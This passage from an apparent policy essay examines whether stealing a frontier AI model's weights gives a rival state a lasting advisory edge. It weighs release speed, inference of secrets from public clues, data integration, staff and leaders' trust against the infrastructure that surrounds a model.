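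The major power's score of 3.5 would not apply to every question. A state with excellent satellites might know little about the owner's cabinet, or have officials who won't pass on bad news. China's overall strength doesn't show how its leaders use advice, and there is too little public evidence to tell.

### How fast models change

When models are replaced quickly, an advisory edge rests more on the surroundings, which outlast any one model. Suppose A's model improves by one point with each release, B's stolen copy stays at 4, and the model and its surroundings count equally. The theft cut the gap between A and B from 2.59 to 1.17. The gap grows to 1.64 after one release and 2.07 after two. By then B has lost most of what it gained, unless it has stolen again or a better free model has appeared.

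The owner benefits from fast progress only if it can put each release into service quickly. FPRI reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for keeping pace with commercial model releases so that staff don't have to work with outdated models. A state that needed a year to install each release would be using models about as old as a thief's. The Pentagon's history suggests that keeping up takes effort. Steckler describes how the US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the final version in June 2025. Software is easier to change than a soldier's training, but the officials who approve it work under similar rules.

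Slow progress can also make the edge depend more on what surrounds the model. If the best models stopped improving, open-weight models would have time to catch up, and every state would have roughly the same model. The exception is a secret model that rivals can't reproduce. If nobody else could match it for years, it would account for much of the edge throughout, and a stolen copy would stay useful for just as long.

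### Could the model rebuild its own surroundings?

The discussion so far assumes that the surroundings are fixed, but a model much better than any human expert might be able to recreate them. If the neighbour stole such a model, the model could study budgets, shipping records, commercial satellite images and sailors' social media posts, and work out much of what the prime minister's secret files contain. It could also write the software to connect the neighbour's databases, draft the procedures and teach the staff how to use the model. The neighbour would then need to steal only the weights.

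AI systems already do this on a smaller scale. They have found useful facts in public sources that few ministries had time to read, written some of their own scaffold, and helped novices catch up with experienced colleagues. Each case involved a single task that was easy to check, and none replaced a government's whole system. But models have improved quickly, so the objection deserves an answer for each part of what surrounds the model.

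#### Inferring secrets

Some secrets can be worked out from public facts, as three young American physicists did with a bomb design. A much better reasoner should find many of these, such as the range of a radar or the weak point of a port's power supply.

Other secrets are choices. Suppose the neighbour's president decides between 3 May and 10 May for the blockade, tells three people and changes nothing else. The public evidence is then the same for either date, so no amount of intelligence can work out from it which date was chosen. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

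Almost all decisions leave some trace. A navy preparing a blockade, for example, has to order fuel and cancel leave. Suppose the chance of a blockade is 30 percent, and a model finds ten small clues, each 1.5 times as likely if a blockade is coming as if it is not. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and the chance rises to 96 percent. A human analyst who noticed only two of them would reach 49 percent. A strong model could therefore discover far more than people do, even without secret information.

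The weak point is that the clues may not be independent. The neighbour's spring exercise also involves fuel orders and cancelled leave, so all ten clues might come from it and together mean almost nothing. The model needs a record of earlier springs to know that. The neighbour could also use its own AI to find and hide the clues it is leaving, or to leave false ones. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* calls some limits on forecasting "insuperable" and discusses breaks in a trend among them. A better model would make more things knowable, but some would remain unknowable.

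A strong model might also get secrets by breaking into networks instead of inferring them. Hackers suspected of ties to China had reportedly used an AI tool against American agencies by late 2026, though they reached only unclassified systems. Hacking could supply much of the intelligence that a stolen model lacks, but the thief would have to steal that intelligence as well as the model. The defender could use a similar model to find and fix security holes.

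#### Software and records

The objection is strongest for writing the integration software. If a model can program well, reading each database and converting its records might take weeks instead of years. The rival's own agencies would still have to grant access, and many will resist sharing files with a foreign model or with each other. Only a leader with authority over them can settle that. Security checks also need someone to accept the risk, which a reckless leader could do immediately.

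A model can organise existing records but can't recover data that nobody recorded. Steckler cites an Army official who in 2024 described the service's data as unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". A strong model could label that data. He also cites a Navy technology officer who said his service captures only tiny percentages of the data its warships produce. A rival with the same problem would have to install recording equipment and then wait for the data to build up.

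#### Staff, trust and authority

A model could teach analysts to read its answers, but it can't speed up the feedback on new questions. It might also make some analysts unnecessary, since a leader whose AI adviser is far better than the staff may do best to follow its advice. What surrounds the model would then matter less, even if no one had rebuilt it.

This argument works only if the leader knows the model is that good. A very capable adviser might be persuasive, but that isn't evidence that its advice is right. A president who suspects a planted copy should be warier of an adviser that argues well. Even if tests satisfy him, he still has to choose to hand over the decision to send ships, and his generals may object.

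| Part | What a much stronger model could do | What would still need time, access or authority |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence feeds | Work out more from public data and help to hack | Satellites, agents and choices that leave no trace |
| Records | Sort and label existing files | Files that nobody kept |
| Scaffold and connections | Write most of the software | Access to each agency's data |
| Staff | Train them or do some of their work | Feedback on new questions |
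| Procedures | Draft them | A leader who orders people to follow them |
| Trust | Supply reasons and test results | The leader's willingness to accept unwelcome advice |

The owner has the same model and can put it to the same uses. In the earlier case, where the model and its surroundings count equally, if the stolen model raises B's surroundings from 2 to 3.5, B's advice rates 3.74 and the theft has closed 90 percent of the original gap. If the model has also raised A's surroundings by 1.5 points, to 5.5, A rates 4.69 and the theft has closed 63 percent. Rebuilding helps the weaker side more in this example, partly because the formula makes each extra point worth less to the side that already has more.

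Aschenbrenner's scenario goes further, because the thief uses the stolen model to build better models. The thief would still need enough computing power, and the owner would be doing the same thing at the same time. Whether the thief caught up would depend on how much computing power each had and who had started earlier, and stealing the file would change neither.

Steckler expects that a total war with an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers that slow a military's use of AI, because leaders would approve its use quickly and staff would accept it. He expects other barriers to survive, including the difficulty of connecting many systems at once and of manufacturing equipment. A government at war could therefore give a stolen adviser access and authority in days. Launching a satellite would still take much longer, and the neighbour might need years to recruit an agent in the prime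 minister's cabinet office, even if the model had identified exactly whom to approach.
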